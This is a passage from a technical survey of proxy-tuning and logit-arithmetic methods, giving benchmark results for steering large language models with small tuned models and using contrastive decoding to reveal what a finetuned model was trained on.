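| AlpacaFarm, open-ended requests, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, school maths | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

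Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88.1 per cent of the gap between the large base model and the large tuned one, averaged over the five rows. At 13 billion parameters it closed 91.1 per cent. The share varied widely by task, with 97 per cent on open-ended requests but only 65 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 53 per cent on maths. The last row raises the average because proxy-tuning beat direct tuning there, closing more than 100 per cent of the gap.

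The small tuned model alone achieves most of that progress. A stricter measure, used by Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the small tuned model's score and takes the gap between it and the score of the large model tuned directly. By this measure, adding the large base model through proxy-tuning closed 70 per cent of the gap on open-ended requests, 31 per cent on maths and 27 per cent on multiple choice.

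Proxy-tuning did better than direct tuning on TruthfulQA because more of its answers were true (92.3 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent), and they were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge. Raising α from 0.2 to 2 made the 13-billion-parameter model steadily more truthful, but its answers were most informative at 0.4. At higher values it declined to answer more often.

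#### Code and single tasks

The formula did worst when the small model had learned a subject rather than a way of responding. For programming, Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with extensive further training on code. The scores are the percentage chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

| Benchmark | Small code model | 70B base model | Proxy-tuned | 70B code model |
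|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, short Python functions | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, data science problems | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed about 30 per cent of the gap to direct training, and on DS-1000 the small code model did better alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger general model adds little once a small one has specialised.

Training the small model on a single task worked much better. With an expert trained on trivia questions, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.2 to 62.7 per cent, close to the 63.1 per cent for direct training. With an expert trained on GSM, its score rose from 9.6 to 53.9 per cent, against 67.9 for direct training. The GSM training answers end with four hash symbols before the result, a format that the base model would not be expected to use. More than 99.7 per cent of the steered answers followed it. The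 truncation in DExperts would have made this format difficult to produce.

### Long reasoning

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to long reasoning, in which a model checks its work and abandons bad approaches. They steered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned this style from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The anti-expert was the small model before that training. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts, in per cent.

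| Benchmark | Small reasoning model | Large base model | Steered | Large model tuned on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

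Across these five benchmarks and a sixth, steering closed 30 per cent of the gap to the large tuned model, and 45 per cent of the gap to a weaker one trained on only 1,000 examples. The steered model used words associated with backtracking and checking far more often than the base model did, but it sometimes invented contradictions in its own reasoning or failed to recover from a wrong assumption. Steering thus transferred the style of long reasoning more fully than the performance, much as in the algebra example.

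Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model with DPO to correct the large model's mistakes without overriding its correct answers. This raised the score on the hardest MATH problems from 55.3 to 58.5 per cent but lowered the programming score, perhaps because all the training pairs were maths problems. In another test, they used a pair of small models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, to guide a large model that already reasoned at length. The large model's score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of less than one problem on each.

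### How many token choices tuning changes

If tuning mostly changes a model's manner, the tuned and untuned versions should agree on most tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured this on 1,000 requests. The chat version of Llama 2 7B wrote each answer, always taking its most probable token. They then checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text.

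The base model ranked the token first in 77.7 per cent of cases and among its top three in 92.2 per cent. Most tokens outside the top three concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name and the figures for its size were already the base model's first choices. The differences shrank as an answer went on. Two other pairs of models, one built on Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

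This method probably overstates how alike the models are, because at each position the base model has the tuned model's answer so far, which strongly hints at how to continue. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can answer fluently after a prefix such as "Thank you for asking! The". Without such a prefix, it might repeat the question or make up new ones.

Lin and colleagues therefore tried to supply the hint with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which described a helpful assistant and gave three example answers in that style. GPT models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With this prompt, the Mistral base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 with chat tuning. Llama 2 7B did better with chat tuning, averaging 4.47 compared with 4.33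 with the prompt. Lin and colleagues still expect tuning to be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that carry out tasks.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics also changes few tokens, but those tokens matter a great deal. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, trained on problems with checkable answers. On AIME 2024, the next-token distributions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. Supervised tuning on example answers changed the distributions at many more positions.

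The team then let the base model write the solutions, but drew a token from the trained model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse.

| Trained version | Who writes most of the text | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
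| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

These changes affected 4 to 10 per cent of tokens and transferred or erased the whole benefit of training. Where the distributions differed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a reader but led to different solutions.

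### Amplifying the difference in a tuned model

The methods so far use the log-ratio to steer a different, larger model. The log-ratio can also amplify the effect of tuning in the model it came from. This is the weighted form of contrastive decoding, with the tuned model in the role of the large model and its earlier version as the amateur.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses such exaggerated texts as training data. It uses a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO to generate answers with a high log-ratio, then trains a larger model on them. The best settings correspond to an α between 1 and about 2.3. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests.

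| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its original tuning | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary answers from the small DPO model | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Contrastive answers | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Contrastive answers, followed by DPO | 43.0% | 38.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in how the small model generated its answers, so the log-ratio seems to capture what the preference training rewarded. But all of these models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result is about refining an assistant's behaviour, not turning a base model into an assistant.

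#### Revealing what a model was trained on

If the log-ratio contains what a model learned in tuning, exaggerating it should bring that material to the surface. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call this contrastive decoding diffing. An auditor needs the output scores of both versions but not their weights. The method has three parts:

1. It leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model continues plain text instead of acting as an assistant.
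2. It starts each text with nothing or with one vague word, such as "The" or "In", so the opening suggests no subject.
3. It generates 300 tokens with the weighted formula, using α = 1 and a plausibility threshold of κ = 0.1.

The tests covered 20 combinations of four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five subjects, including cake baking, a drug approval and Roman concrete. In each combination, the model had learned invented facts about the subject from synthetic documents. A language model then summarised 50 generated texts, and a grader scored the summary out of 5 by comparing it with the invented facts. A score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. Contrastive decoding diffing averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases. A rival method that uses the model's internal activations averaged 2.42.

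Amplification helped the larger model most, as the average scores over the five subjects show.

| Model and threshold | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, κ = 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Qwen3 32B, κ = 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3 32B, no threshold | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 |

Part of the apparent benefit for Qwen3 comes from removing the threshold, which raised the score from 1.82 to 3.13 even without amplification, presumably because the planted material was often too improbable to pass the threshold. Amplification then added more than a point.

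The method also recovered an unintended feature of the training data, a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who repeatedly appeared as a cake researcher, a drug regulator and a chemist of ancient concrete. Brzozowski and colleagues found the name in 25 to 56 per cent of the training documents for four of the subjects, because the language model that wrote the documents had reused the character. For cake baking, the name occurred in only 0.5 per cent of training documents but in 49 per cent of generated texts, so frequency in the output is not a reliable guide to frequency in the training data.

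### Selection or new information

Proxy-tuning may work by selecting behaviour that the large base model already had, or the log-ratio may add information that the base model lacked.

The idea that tuning selects behaviour the base model already has fits the evidence on assistant style well. A prompt with three examples gets similar behaviour from a strong base model, and the tokens that tuning changes are mostly stylistic. The maths results also fit. Llama 2 70B scored only 9.6 per cent on GSM without examples in the prompt, but O'Brien and Lewis got 51.0 per cent from an older and slightly smaller Llama base model by including eight worked solutions. That is about what chat tuning achieved for Llama 2 70B. The base model could evidently solve many of these problems with a suitable prompt. Proxy-tuning reached only 32.0 per cent, so the small pair did not bring out all of the base model's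 ability.

Selection can't fully explain the effect, though, because log-ratios can carry facts. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, on multiple-choice questions about later news. Further training on relevant articles had raised their small model's accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. Applying its log-ratio raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain, even though the small model was much less accurate than GPT-3.5. The invented facts that Brzozowski and colleagues recovered can't have come from the original models either, although in their formula the output comes mostly from the tuned model itself.

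Reasoning is the hard case. The small number of changed tokens in *Sparse but Critical* suggests that training selects among solutions the base model already had, and the Qwen team reads it that way. But picking one of three tokens 280 times can convey up to 444 bits, and even 38 such choices can convey up to 60. An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only 10 bits, so the trained model could in principle pass on the entire answer through tokens that the base model already found plausible. On AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that four steered attempts were more likely to include a correct answer than sixteen from the base model, and the gap widened with more attempts. If the base model already had the solutions, the gap should eventually close, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether it does.

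To separate the two readings for factual questions, an experiment could give the large base model the real question and the small pair a copy with the crucial name replaced by a placeholder. If the question asked for Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the small pair could still favour a place over a date but could not favour Paris. If steering worked as well as before, the small pair would be supplying only the form of the answer. Any drop in performance would measure how much factual knowledge the small pair had supplied. As a control, the test should include invented facts that only the small tuned model has learned, and steering should fail on these once the name is hidden.

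Hiding the subject is harder in mathematics, where the numbers recur at every step. A better test there would be to sample thousands of solutions per problem from the base model, with worked examples in the prompt, and see whether it ever solves the problems that only the steered model solved. The solutions would need checking line by line, because there are only a thousand possible answers and the base model will sometimes guess the right one.
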